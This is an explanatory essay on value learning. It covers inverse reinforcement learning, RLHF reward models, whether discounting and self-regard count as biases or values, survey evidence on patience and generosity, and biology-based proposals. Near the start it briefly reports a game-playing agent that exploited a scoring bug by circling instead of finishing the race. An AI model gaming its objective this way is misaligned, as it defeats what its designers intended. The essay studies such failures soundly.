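# Learning AI objectives from stable regularities of human preference

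## Value learning and the regularities of human choice

In value learning, researchers infer the objective an AI system should pursue from human behaviour or judgements instead of writing it by hand. An algorithm infers what people want from records of what they chose, or of which of two outcomes they preferred. Some proposals also assume from the start that certain patterns in human choice are so widespread that the algorithm can take them as given. Two such patterns are that people favour themselves over others and the near future over the distant future. Whether an AI's objective can be based on patterns like these depends partly on facts about people and partly on a judgement that those facts may not settle.

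Hand-written objectives often go wrong because designers write down something close to what they want, and the system then pursues what they wrote. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a program that learned to play the racing game CoastRunners but never finished the course, because it had found a bug that gave it a high score for crashing round in circles. Objectives for ordinary tasks are also hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving, which people do well enough even though it is hard to specify exactly how a driver should weigh different considerations against each other.

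A system trained to copy people, without learning an objective, can at best match human performance. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes a larger goal, a system that knows what people care about and gets more of it than they could by themselves. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, state the same goal formally. They assume that a person's actions serve his preferences imperfectly, estimate those preferences from his actions, and then compute a course of action that serves them better. An objective also carries over to new situations, unlike a record of past actions, which is why Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called it the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

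### Policy, behavioural model, reward function

Every inference of this kind has three parts. The policy is a full description of what the person does in each situation, and the algorithm observes it or a sample of it. The reward function assigns a number to each outcome or action to represent what the person wants. The behavioural model is the assumed link from the reward function to the policy. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines this model as a function that takes a reward function and returns the policy of someone who has it. The algorithm works backwards from the observed policy to the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann call the behavioural model the planner and use it to represent all of a person's rationality, irrationality and bias.

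*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit, and regrets each cigarette. What an algorithm infers about this person's values depends on its behavioural model. If the model assumes that people do what they most want, apart from random slips, the algorithm will infer that the person values smoking highly, because daily smoking is too regular to be a slip. If the model assumes that people give in to immediate temptation, the same behaviour is compatible with a reward function that puts health first. Both models could predict tomorrow's smoking equally well, so predictive accuracy can't show which one has correctly identified what the person values.

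*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) states that one can deduce the reward function from the policy and the planner together, but not from the policy alone. This slightly overstates what can be deduced, since Skalse and Abate point out that several reward functions can yield the same policy under a single behavioural model. Researchers call this issue identifiability, meaning whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one reward function. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For instance, doubling every number in a reward function doesn't change the ranking of outcomes.

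A pessimistic commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* argued that people turn to data because they cannot write down their values without error, but somebody still has to specify how the data bear on those values, and that specification can contain errors too. This seems right, though incomplete. Value learning moves the hand-written part from the objective to the behavioural model. The hope is that there is less to write there and that it is easier to get right.

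Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour by inverting a behavioural model. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds a policy that earns a lot of reward. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) posed the IRL problem for an agent that behaves optimally. Later work mostly assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent, which picks better options more often but errs at random. The probability that it takes action a in situation s is proportional to exp(β·Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect after taking a and acting well from then on. At β = 0 the agent chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more reliably. The model can represent any amount of random error but no systematic bias.

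Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard method for training language models. As Sun and van der Schaar (2025) describe in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, people first compare two answers to the same query and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give each answer a score r, on the assumption that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))). If the scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to prefer either answer; if A scores one point higher, the rater prefers it about 73% of the time. Training then adjusts the language model towards answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Comparisons are popular because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Where written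 examples exist, developers usually train the model to copy them, but Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, use inverse reinforcement learning to extract an explicit reward from the examples instead.

Sun and van der Schaar count RLHF as a form of IRL, and it has the same three parts. The raters' marks are the observed behaviour, the scores are the reward function, and the probability formula is the behavioural model. That formula is Boltzmann rationality with two options. It models raters' errors as random, so if most raters lean the same way for a bad reason, that bias is learned as part of the scores.

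### Self-regard and discounting

Self-regard means giving one's own outcomes more weight than other people's. The simplest formula for the value of an outcome is (own gain) + w × (other person's gain), with w below 1. Someone with w = 0.5 prefers $60 for herself to $100 for a stranger, because the stranger's $100 is worth $50 to her. At w = 1, she would prefer that the stranger get the $100.

Discounting means giving a reward less weight the longer one has to wait for it. Two formulas dominate the literature. Exponential discounting gives a reward at delay t the weight γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. Hyperbolic discounting gives it the weight 1/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience. Both curves fall with delay, and over a short stretch they can look alike. But hyperbolic discounting, unlike exponential discounting, can reverse a person's preference between two future rewards as they get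 closer.

Evans and colleagues illustrate this with the weight 1/(1 + d), where d is the delay in days. An agent offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow values the $100 in full and the $110 at 110/2 = 55, so it takes the $100. If both payments are delayed by another 30 days, the $100 is worth 100/31, about 3.23, and the $110 is worth 110/32, about 3.44, so the agent prefers to wait for the larger sum. When day 30 arrives, the agent faces the original choice, abandons its plan and takes the $100. Its preference switches nine days before the earlier payment, when both options are worth exactly 10.

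An exponential discounter never reverses its preference in this way. It prefers $110 on one day to $100 the day before whenever 1.1 × γ is greater than 1, however far off the two days are. Skalse and Abate call this property temporal consistency, and they cite a proof, going back to Strotz in 1955, that exponential discounting is the only form that has it. Hyperbolic discounting allows reversals but does not produce one in every case. If k is below 0.1 per day, the agent in the dollar example waits for the $110 at every distance, so someone who observed only that choice would see no inconsistency.

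A discount function does not yet determine behaviour, because an agent whose preferences will reverse may or may not see it coming. Naive agents fail to foresee the reversal, and sophisticated agents foresee it. Skalse and Abate work through a small example with the weight 1/(1 + t). Buying a gym membership costs 1, exercising one step later costs 16, and the benefit one step after that is worth 30. Going home is worth 0 at any point. Seen from the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home. Once the agent has paid, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home looks better. The naive agent buys the membership and never uses it. The sophisticated agent works out that it would not exercise, and so it doesn't buy. (Skalse and Abate also define a resolute agent, which sticks to its first plan and does exercise.)

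These agents have the same reward function and the same discounting but behave quite differently. The sophisticated agent goes straight home, just as a person with no interest in fitness would. Foresight can also produce behaviour that looks odd to an observer. Evans and colleagues describe Beth, who takes a longer route to a vegetarian café because the short one passes a doughnut shop where she knows she would stop. An algorithm that assumes random error would have to treat her detour as noise, though it is good evidence of where she wanted to eat.

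### Bias or value

A regularity can enter the inference through either the behavioural model or the reward function. If it is in the behavioural model, the algorithm treats it as a bias, using it to explain what the person did but leaving it out of the inferred objective. If it is in the reward function, the algorithm treats it as a value, and the AI keeps it.

Suppose an AI assistant collects money for the person who chose $100 today over $110 tomorrow. If the weight 1/(1 + d) is in the behavioural model, her reward function values a dollar equally whenever it arrives, so the assistant waits a day and collects $110. If the weight is in the reward function, the assistant takes the $100, as she did, and may also inherit her reversals. An assistant that reapplied the weights each day would choose $110 on day 31 over $100 on day 30, then switch to the $100 when day 30 arrived. One that kept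 the weights from the first day would stay with the $110. A designer who treats the discounting as a value therefore still has to decide which of these ways the assistant should apply it.

The same applies to self-regard. An assistant that treats its owner's w = 0.5 as a value secures her the $60, but one that treats it as a bias ignores w and sends the stranger $100.

Both readings fit her past choices equally well, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that observing more of her behaviour would not decide between them without some further assumption. Researchers have adopted both. Evans and colleagues treat hyperbolic discounting as a bias, placing it in the agent's planning and recovering the undiscounted preferences underneath. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis include exponential discounting in the agent's utility, as is conventional in reinforcement learning, so a policy that is better by their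 standard is still impatient. A designer could also take an intermediate position, discarding the sharp pull of the next few hours but keeping a mild preference for sooner over later.

### What a fixed constraint needs

An algorithm can also learn a regularity from data. Evans and colleagues leave open how steeply an agent discounts and whether it is naive, then use its observed choices to narrow down both. With a fixed constraint, the designer instead assumes the regularity before inference starts, and no data revise it. This leaves fewer unknowns, but if the constraint is wrong, more evidence will not correct it, and the algorithm may become very confident in a mistaken reward function. Boltzmann rationality is a fixed constraint when a designer simply assumes it.

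The regularity has to be widespread. Suppose the designer fixes the weight on a reward d days away at 1/(1 + d) for everybody, and the algorithm observes someone who is indifferent between a concert tonight and a dinner tomorrow. It will infer that he values the dinner twice as much as the concert. If he doesn't discount at all, he values them equally, and the constraint has introduced a factor-of-two error into the learned objective. A looser constraint, such as that people give sooner rewards at least as much weight as later ones, would be true of more people but would rule out fewer reward functions. How steeply people discount, and how much they differ, are empirical questions.

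The regularity also has to be stable. An estimate of a person's patience that was accurate last year will distort the inference this year if her patience has changed with her age or income. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, one participant observed that a person given different life experiences would end up with different values, and doubted that a single consistent objective underlay them all. One reply was to start from the person as she is now, including her memories. That sets a date for the inference but doesn't ensure that the regularity will hold after that date.

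Finally, the designer has to know whether the regularity is a bias or a value. Even if a pattern held for every person at every age, the assistant would still not know whether to wait for the $110. Armstrong and Mindermann call the extra premises that settle such questions normative assumptions. They note that people routinely judge one another irrational and often agree in these judgements, and they infer that people already share such premises. But the shared premises may not be correct, and they may not cover discounting or self-regard.

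### Behaviour shaped by training

Stability is hardest to judge when the behaviour is a product of training. Behaviour that a person has acquired through reinforcement, instruction or habit may persist after it stops serving their aims. The system learning the person's preferences can even be the source of the training. Armstrong and Mindermann describe software that shows people manipulative advertisements and, when they buy the product, infers that they really like it.

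An AI model's choices come almost entirely from its training. A language model first learns to predict human text, which Sun and van der Schaar describe as imitation, and RLHF or a similar method then trains it towards answers that raters preferred. If the model takes the $100 today, it may be reproducing the impatience of the people who wrote the text, or repeating the kind of answer that raters rewarded. In either case, the choice would not show that the model has an aim of its own that the $100 serves.

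## Surveys and experiments on self-regard and discounting

For decades, economists and psychologists have asked people to choose between money now and money later, and have given them money to share with someone else. The results bear on whether self-regard and discounting are widespread and stable enough for a designer to fix in advance. A fixed constraint could specify the direction of a regularity (later rewards count for less), the shape of the curve (exponential or hyperbolic), or the size of a parameter (such as the discount parameter k). The evidence is much better for the direction than for the shape or the size.

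### From a list of choices to a discount rate

Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Time Preferences*, gathered 222 papers on discounting and found that more than 60% relied on choices between an earlier and a later payment. Typically, a participant works down a list of choices: $10 today or $11 tomorrow, $10 today or $12 tomorrow, and so on. When she switches to the later payment, the researcher concludes that she finds an amount near the one in that row just as good as $10 today. Her required rate of return is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the later amount to the sooner one. Someone who is indifferent between $20 today and $30 in a week has a required rate of ln(30/20), or 40.5%, for that week.

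To turn this into a discount rate, the researcher has to assume something about how people spend and value money. Many researchers assume that participants spend each payment on the day it arrives, and that every extra dollar is worth as much as the last. Under these assumptions, someone who is indifferent between $100 today and $120 in a year gives a dollar next year a weight of 100/120, so γ is 0.83 per year. But most people get less value from each extra dollar. If the value of x dollars is √x, the weight is √100/√120, which makes γ 0.91 and halves the annual discount rate from 18% to 9%. Her answers fit both figures equally well, so the researcher needs other evidence, such as her choices between gambles, to decide between them.

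A list with only one delay also can't show the shape of the discount curve. Suppose each dollar is worth the same to someone who matches $100 today with $120 in a year. To wait two years, they will need $144 if they discount exponentially and $140 if they discount hyperbolically. To detect that $4 gap, researchers have to use several delays and participants have to answer quite precisely.

### Patience around the world

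Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, first asked 13,629 people in 61 countries to choose between about 10% of their country's average monthly household income at once and 110% of that amount in a year ($500 or $550 in the United States). Participants who took the $500 were then offered $600 in a year and, if they still wouldn't wait, $750. For those who chose to wait, the later payment fell to $510 and then $505. Participants also answered the same questions about bills they would have to pay, and about gains ten times as large. The researchers scored everyone from 0 (always patient) to 19 (always impatient).

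Ruggeri and colleagues found discounting in every country. Average scores ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina, but people in the same country differed far more than the national averages did, and nationality never explained more than 20% of the variation in scores. They conclude that discounting is "globalizable (though not universal)", because it appears in every country but not in every person. The payments were imaginary. Cohen and colleagues see little sign that people answer differently when the money is real, though the experiments that compared the two directly were small.

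*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) had better samples. In 2012, Gallup interviewed about 80,000 people for the study, with a nationally representative sample in each of 76 countries. Interviewers asked five questions, each depending on the previous answer, to estimate the payment in 12 months that a person would find as good as a fixed payment today. The researchers combined this estimate with each person's rating of their own willingness to wait. Differences between countries made up 13.5% of the variation in patience on this measure. Patience differed significantly in 83% of pairs of countries, but knowing which country someone comes from reduces the standard deviation of a guess about their patience by only about 7%. Some of the remaining variation is probably measurement error, because interviewers had seven or eight minutes for all the questions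 on preferences.

Neither survey provides a value at which a designer could fix k. Ruggeri and colleagues counted impatient answers, and Falk and colleagues rescaled their measure so that the world average is zero, which allows comparisons between people but removes the absolute level of discounting. The surveys do show that a single value for the world or for a country would be wrong for most of the people it covered.

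It's less clear why countries differ. *Universal time preference* pools many studies into one patience score per country. This score correlates at 0.89 with Falk and colleagues' measure, so the ranking of countries seems fairly robust, though some of the agreement is automatic because the score pools earlier results. Ruggeri and colleagues found less discounting in richer countries and much more where inflation was extreme. But *Cultural Differences in Investing in Others and in the Future* describes a survey of students in 45 countries in which discount rates had little or no relation to income, inflation or interest rates, and a closer one to cultural attitudes towards time. The non-Western participants all studied economics or business, so their answers may poorly reflect how their countries' economies affect most people.

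Inflation can lead people who aren't impatient to make impatient choices. At 50% inflation, $750 in a year buys what $500 buys today, so even someone who cares equally about both years has no reason to wait. Falk and colleagues asked their participants to imagine that prices would stay the same. An algorithm that learns from ordinary behaviour has no such control, so unless it models prices, it will mistake a sensible response to inflation for a preference about time.

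### The shape of the curve

Ruggeri and colleagues tested for the reversals that hyperbolic discounting allows by looking for people who would take $500 now over $550 in a year, but $550 in two years over $500 in one. This pattern, which researchers call present bias, appeared in every country but only in a minority of participants. The rest weren't necessarily exponential discounters, since people who always take the earlier money never reverse, even if they discount hyperbolically. This may be why most kinds of inconsistency were rarer in countries with high inflation.

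Other inconsistencies in the same study are a problem for any curve that depends on delay alone. Some people took $500 now over $550 in a year but preferred $5,500 in a year to $5,000 now. The most common inconsistency, shown by 40% of participants, was discounting gains more than losses. For example, someone might choose to receive $500 now over $550 in a year, but also choose to pay $500 now rather than $550 in a year. The first choice implies that a dollar in a year counts for less than 0.91 of a dollar now, and the second implies that it counts for more. A designer could add separate rates for gains, losses, small sums and large sums, but would then have to set several parameters for each person.

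Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, measured how strong present bias is on average. They used a common alternative to the hyperbola, in which an immediate reward has a weight of 1 and a reward at a later time t has a weight of b × γ^t. If b is 1, this is exponential discounting. If b is below 1, every later reward is reduced by the same extra factor, and preferences can reverse. In the experiments they pooled, participants divided a budget between two dates and earned interest on the money they left for the later one. By varying the dates and the interest rate, researchers could estimate b, γ and the declining value of extra money together.

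The pooled experiments produced 220 estimates of b, from 28 articles. About three quarters were below 1, and the average was 0.95 or 0.99 depending on the statistical method. For money, b was close to 1. For choices about when to do tedious work, it was between 0.88 and 0.91. Less precise studies tended to find more present bias, which suggests selective reporting. Correcting for this left b near 1 for money and at 0.90 to 0.93 for work. In the version published in 2021, Imai and colleagues say the difference between money and other rewards weakens after the correction.

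The average present bias in these experiments is much smaller than that of the agent who took $100 today over $110 tomorrow. If b is 0.95 and there is no other discounting over a single day, $110 tomorrow is worth $104.50 today, so someone with the average bias would wait.

But the estimates depend heavily on where researchers look. Cohen and colleagues report that Laibson and co-authors, who fitted the same kind of model to how American households save and borrow, got a b of 0.50. A study of job search by Paserman put it at about 0.5 for low-paid workers and 0.9 for high-paid ones. I don't think it would be safe to fix a number

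 that moves by a factor of two between laboratory experiments and household accounts.

A discount curve may be the wrong description of how people choose between earlier and later payments. Ericson, White and colleagues (2015), in *Money Earlier or Later?*, found that simple rules of thumb predicted these choices better than discounting models did. In the best of these rules, people weigh the absolute and percentage differences between the two options. If people choose this way, a discount curve only summarises their answers to a given set of questions and may not carry over to new ones.

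### Money and consumption

Another objection to all of this evidence from money is that people don't usually enjoy money on the day they receive it. Cohen and colleagues explain why this matters. Suppose someone can both borrow and save at 5% a year, and a researcher offers her $100 now or $110 in a year. She should choose the $110 however impatient she is, because if she wants to spend $100 today, she can borrow it, repay $105 next year and still have $5 left. If the later payment is only $104, she should take the $100 even if she is very patient, because she can save it and have $105 in a year. Her answers therefore reveal the interest rate she faces rather than her preferences over time.

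Nearly 90% of the papers in their survey nevertheless assumed, openly or not, that people consume money when it arrives. Some evidence clearly contradicts this. In one experiment, participants chose between an immediate cheque and a larger one two weeks later, and more than half of those who took the immediate cheque waited over two weeks to cash it. But people don't spread windfalls over their whole lives either. A 20-year-old who received $100 and did so would spend about a penny more a day, whereas American households spent an estimated 65% of their 2008 tax rebates within three months.

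Experiments with food, drink and unpleasant work avoid much of this problem, since people experience these when they get them. Participants generally discount such things more steeply than money, and the curve is closer to a hyperbola. People therefore still appear to discount despite the objection, which if anything suggests that questions about money understate present bias. But the objection does cast doubt on applying estimates from money experiments to meals, exercise or working hours. Measured time preference is also a weak predictor of real decisions about the future. Cohen and colleagues find that it almost always explains less than 5% of the differences between people.

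### Dividing money with a stranger

The standard experiment on self-regard is the dictator game. One participant, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a second, who has no say. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled 129 papers covering more than 41,000 games. On average, dictators gave away about 28% of the money. About 36% gave nothing, 17% split the money equally and 5% gave everything.

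On average, then, people favour themselves. But the simple formula, with its fixed weight w on the other person's gain, can't describe most of them, because nearly two thirds of dictators gave something. If w is below 1, each dollar a dictator gives away costs her a dollar and is worth only w dollars to her, so the formula predicts that she'll keep everything.

One way to repair the formula is to assume that people dislike inequality. In Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 model, a person values an outcome at her own payoff, minus a × (the amount by which she is behind), minus g × (the amount by which she is ahead). Suppose a dictator has $100 and her g is 0.6. Keeping everything is worth 100 − 0.6 × 100 = 40. Keeping $70 and giving $30 is worth 70 − 0.6 × 40 = 46. An equal split is worth 50, so she splits equally. If her g is 0.3, the same three options are worth 70, 58 and 50, so she keeps everything.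 The switch comes at g = 0.5, and under the model only people with exactly that g might give an amount between nothing and half. Yet around 42% of dictators in Engel's data gave an amount other than nothing, half or everything.

Another repair is to let each extra dollar matter less to whoever gets it. If the dictator's value is ln(own money) + w × ln(other person's money), she gives away a share of w/(1 + w). At w = 0.4, this is $29 out of $100, close to the average gift. Under the simple formula, someone who gives $29 must have a w of at least 1. An algorithm that observed this gift could therefore conclude either that she cares about a stranger less than half as much as about herself or that she cares just as much, depending on which formula the designer chose.

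The inequality formula does better in the ultimatum game, in which the second player can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. If a is 0.5, an offer of $20 out of $100 is worth 20 − 0.5 × 60 = −10, so the second player prefers to reject it. In a 2004 meta-analysis, Oosterbeek and colleagues found that offers averaged 40% and that second players rejected 16% of them. Dictators gave 28%, which suggests that some of the apparent generosity in the ultimatum game is fear of rejection. An algorithm that left out the threat of rejection would overestimate people's concern for others.

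Generosity varies between individuals and between societies, as patience does. Henrich and colleagues (2005) ran experiments in 15 small-scale societies and found none that behaved as purely selfish players would. *Social preferences across different populations* reviews studies in which groups with more exposure to markets made higher offers in both games, but notes that Engel's pooled data may show a somewhat different pattern. *Are Women More Generous Than Men?* (Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson, 2020) combines data on 15,016 dictators and finds that women gave 4 percentage points more than men, a small difference compared with the spread among individuals.

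Falk and colleagues measured altruism by asking people how willing they were to give to good causes and how much of an unexpected €1,000 they would donate. Differences between countries accounted for 12.3% of the variation in altruism, almost the same share as for patience. Across countries, the correlation between average patience and average altruism was about zero, so a designer would need separate evidence to estimate each.

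### Closeness to the other person

How much people give also depends on how close they are to the other person. Jones and Rachlin (2006) asked participants to picture the 100 people closest to them, in order of closeness, and to choose between money for themselves and money for the person at a given position N. They found that the value participants placed on the other person's money fell with N as 1/(1 + kN), the same hyperbolic form as for delay, and called this social discounting.

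The w in the simple formula then becomes a curve. If k = 0.05, for example, money for the closest person has a weight of 0.95, money for the 20th 0.5, and money for the 100th 0.17. Someone choosing between $60 for herself and $100 for another person would give the $100 to anyone in the first 13 places on her list and otherwise keep the $60. An algorithm given only her choices about close friends would infer that she is nearly impartial.

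*Cultural Differences in Investing in Others and in the Future* compares Hunan in China, St. Louis in the United States, and Turkana in Kenya. Social distance affected choices in all three places, with the largest effect size in Hunan and the smallest in St. Louis. Three sites are too few to show that the pattern is universal, but they suggest that it isn't peculiar to American students. To use this pattern, an algorithm would also need to know where each affected person ranks in social distance from the user, which is much harder to observe than a date.

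### The same people at different times

A population's average can stay the same while the individuals in it change. Meier and Sprenger (2015) gave choice lists to the same people in two consecutive years. Average discounting hardly moved, but some individuals' answers did. If answers a year apart had a correlation of 0.5, people who were one standard deviation more patient than average in the first year would be, on average, half a standard deviation more patient than average in the second. Some of that change would be real and some would come from noise in the first measurement, and two rounds of data can't separate them.

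Changes in people's finances also alter their answers to questions about delayed payments. Cohen and colleagues describe a study by Krupka and Stephens of 1,194 people who answered such questions between 1972 and 1974. The rate of return people required for waiting rose by 35 percentage points over the period, but fell for households whose finances improved. Krupka and Stephens argue that inflation and tighter budgets explain these movements better than a change in patience. Consistent with this, Carvalho, Meier and Wang compared low-income participants before and after payday and found a significant difference in present bias over money but not over work. Preferences about time may therefore be steadier than choices about money suggest, but an algorithm would have to observe the right kind of choice to benefit from that steadiness.

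Giving also depends on the situation. Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed Engel's data in 2014 and confirmed most of his results, but found that dictators gave less when they could also take money from the other player. Hoffman, McCabe and Smith found that giving fell by about half when even the experimenter couldn't tell who had given what. These studies compare groups, so they don't show how any one person would change. They do suggest that a value of w inferred from public behaviour would be too high for private decisions, or that people's public behaviour reflects concern for their reputation as well as for the recipient.

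### What an algorithm could hold fixed

The safest assumption to fix is the direction of discounting, that later rewards never count for more than sooner ones, but how much an algorithm can learn from it depends on what the person chooses. Suppose someone gives up a three-day holiday this summer for a four-day one next summer. Under this assumption, the longer holiday must be worth at least as much to her as the shorter one. If she takes the three-day holiday instead, the longer one might be worth less to her, or it might be worth ten times as much if she discounts very steeply, and the assumption allows both. If the algorithm also knew that she gives a reward a year later at least 0.8 times the weight of the same reward now, it could conclude that the longer holiday was worth at most 1.25 times as much as the shorter one.

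The same holds for self-regard. If someone gives up $10 so that a stranger can have a meal, and she counts the stranger's benefit no more than her own, she must think the meal is worth at least $10 to him. If she keeps the $10, we can't infer anything about the meal's value to him. An algorithm that assumes only the direction of impatience and self-regard, and not their strength, can therefore learn something when people wait or give, but very little when they act impatiently or out of self-regard.

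For those choices, the algorithm needs the size of the parameter, which varies most. A designer could use the spread of patience in a population as a starting estimate and let the algorithm adjust it for each person, as Evans and colleagues did when they inferred from an agent's choices how steeply it discounts. The designer would need separate estimates for money, food and work, and some record of the person's income, debts and borrowing costs. Otherwise, the algorithm could infer that someone had become less patient when she had only run short of cash before payday.

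## Proposals that ground human values in biology

Because patience and generosity vary from person to person, a designer might look to biology for something that varies less. People inherit similar brains from the same ancestors, so evolution and neuroscience might show what their values have in common. A designer could then give an AI that knowledge before it observes anyone. Three proposals take this approach. One starts from a list of emotions, another from a theory of how the brain assigns value, and the third from an evolutionary definition of human values. None of them reports a working system.

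### Emotions shared with other mammals

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, divide human values into three parts: values shared with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. They suggest that an AI could start with the mammalian part and learn the rest by observation. For the mammalian part, they use a list from the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven, who hold that all mammals share seven emotional systems, located mainly below the cortex. Seeking drives exploration and supports the other systems. Rage directs an animal at a particular threat, fear at first makes it freeze, and lust governs courtship and mating. Care is tenderness towards offspring and other loved ones. Panic or grief is the pain of separation, which drives animals to reunite. Play builds friendships and teaches skills.

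Sarma and Hay give the example of a household robot that works out that the family pet is nutritious but not that the family loves it. A robot that already expected mammals to form attachments would need less evidence to avoid this mistake. Suppose it is deciding whether a family keeps its rabbit as a companion or for food, and that stroking the rabbit is three times as likely if it is a companion. Each time the robot sees someone stroke the rabbit, the odds in favour of "companion" triple. It needs seven such observations to be 99.9% sure if it starts at even odds, but only three if it starts at 99 to 1 in favour of "companion". Needing fewer observations matters because a robot that acts while it is still learning can do harm.

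Evidence can overturn a starting belief of this kind, so it is not a fixed constraint. A robot might start at 99 to 1 in favour of "companion" when the family means to eat the rabbit. If each sign of this is three times as likely under the food hypothesis, the robot needs eleven observations to become 99.9% sure that the rabbit is food. It would need seven if it started from even odds.

But the seven systems are too general to supply those 99-to-1 odds. As Sarma and Hay point out, people on a farm may treat the same animal as both companion and food. A robot can't work out which animals people care about, or how much, just from the fact that people have a care system. The designer also has to decide whether to treat each system as a bias or a value, since few people would want an assistant that helped them act on every burst of rage. The seven systems also don't include self-regard or discounting.

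Sarma and Hay hope that shared emotions underlie many apparent conflicts of value. If one friend wants Indian food and the other wants Italian, the first may really want spice and the second noodles, and a Thai restaurant would please both. This works when the underlying wants are compatible, but it helps less when two people both want the larger share of a sum of money.

The science behind the list may also be unreliable. In *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (Sarma, Hay and Safron, 2017), the original pair and a psychologist acknowledge that researchers in several fields have often failed to replicate published studies. They propose starting with the findings that support the most other work on human values. Replication can't settle disagreements about what the results mean, however. Panksepp thought that emotions come from inherited programs. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett thinks that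 people construct them largely through social inference, and she questions how researchers have interpreted the animal and brain studies. Sarma and colleagues suggest workshops and journal issues to resolve disputes like this. If Barrett is right, the mammalian part of human values is smaller than the proposal assumes, and an AI would have to learn more by observation.

### Values as learned associations

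Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, starts from how the brain learns and argues that choices alone are a poor guide to values. In one test, children point at one of two trays of treats and receive the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with more treats, even though they understand the rule. An algorithm that relied only on their choices would infer that they prefer fewer treats.

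His alternative relies on a distinction in reinforcement learning between reward, which an agent receives in a situation, and value, which is the future reward it can expect from there. Evolution favours animals that leave many descendants, but an animal can't observe how an action will affect that number, so it needs more immediate rewards, such as the taste of food. Singh and colleagues formalised this idea by scoring the fitness of the life an agent leads under each possible reward function in each environment. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average score. In one of their simulations, agents could do nothing to raise their fitness until halfway through their lives. The optimal reward function rewarded them for practising simple actions they would need later, which may explain why young animals play.

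Sotala defines human values as concepts that group situations in which a person has received rewards. The good or bad feeling attached to each concept encodes, at least in part, the brain's estimate of its value. Someone who is attacked on a street may come to dread walking there, much as a reinforcement learning algorithm passes the value of an event back to the situations that precede it. The feelings also depend on the state of the body. Rats normally dislike intense salt, but they like it when they are short of salt.

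To use this definition, a value learner would first learn what a person finds rewarding. It would then map her concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes. If an outcome were unfamiliar to her, the learner would predict how rewarding she would find living with it.

The definition also gives a way to separate biases from values. Wanting and liking depend on different processes in the brain, and Sotala mainly counts what people like as their values, because wanting something without liking it seems closer to a compulsion. If a daily smoker craves cigarettes but no longer enjoys them, his smoking would count as a bias. The answer is less obvious for a smoker who enjoys every cigarette but wishes to quit. Favoring liking over wanting is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and Sotala calls it a preliminary conjecture. The distinction doesn't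 settle what to do about discounting. In standard reinforcement learning, an agent's estimate of value gives later rewards less weight, so an AI that copied a person's feelings about outcomes would also copy her impatience unless the designer removed it.

Sotala's definition counts a concept as an intrinsic value when it stays attractive after the reward that made it attractive has gone. Someone who learned to save money in hard times may go on valuing thrift when she is rich. An observer could mistake her saving for a habit that has outlived its purpose. An AI would have to find out whether she still likes saving, which it couldn't learn from her bank records. Sotala concedes that his framework is too vague to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against desires they endorse.

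Researchers disagree about how much of this machinery people inherit. On one view, evolution supplies only a few crude reward signals and people acquire nearly all their values from experience, so biology would reveal little about what a particular adult wants. Evolutionary psychologists reply that finding food, choosing a mate and avoiding predators require different judgements, and that an animal with a single general measure of success would learn too slowly and be too easy to manipulate. They therefore expect people to inherit many specialised reward systems. Sotala's definition is compatible with either view, because it says people learn their values from whatever rewards they inherit. Even if people inherit many systems, an AI would need to know a person's history, because two people with the same inherited fear of pain will feel differently about a street if only one of them was attacked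 there.

### Evolutionary psychology as a definition

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and defines human values as the evolved adaptations that shape which outcomes people prefer. Some of these serve the individual and their relatives, such as wanting all the money in the local bank. Others are compromises that let people live in groups, such as accepting that most of the money belongs to someone else. Together, these values rank some outcomes clearly (killing everyone is very bad) but leave many questions open, including how to balance individual freedom against group cohesion. Many different AI objectives would therefore be consistent with them.

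The post offers this definition in place of coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, an AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and act on the wishes that converged. The post's objection is that nobody knows whether the wishes would converge, or whether they could converge on only one answer. Evolutionary psychologists instead start from the preferences people already have and try to explain where they came from.

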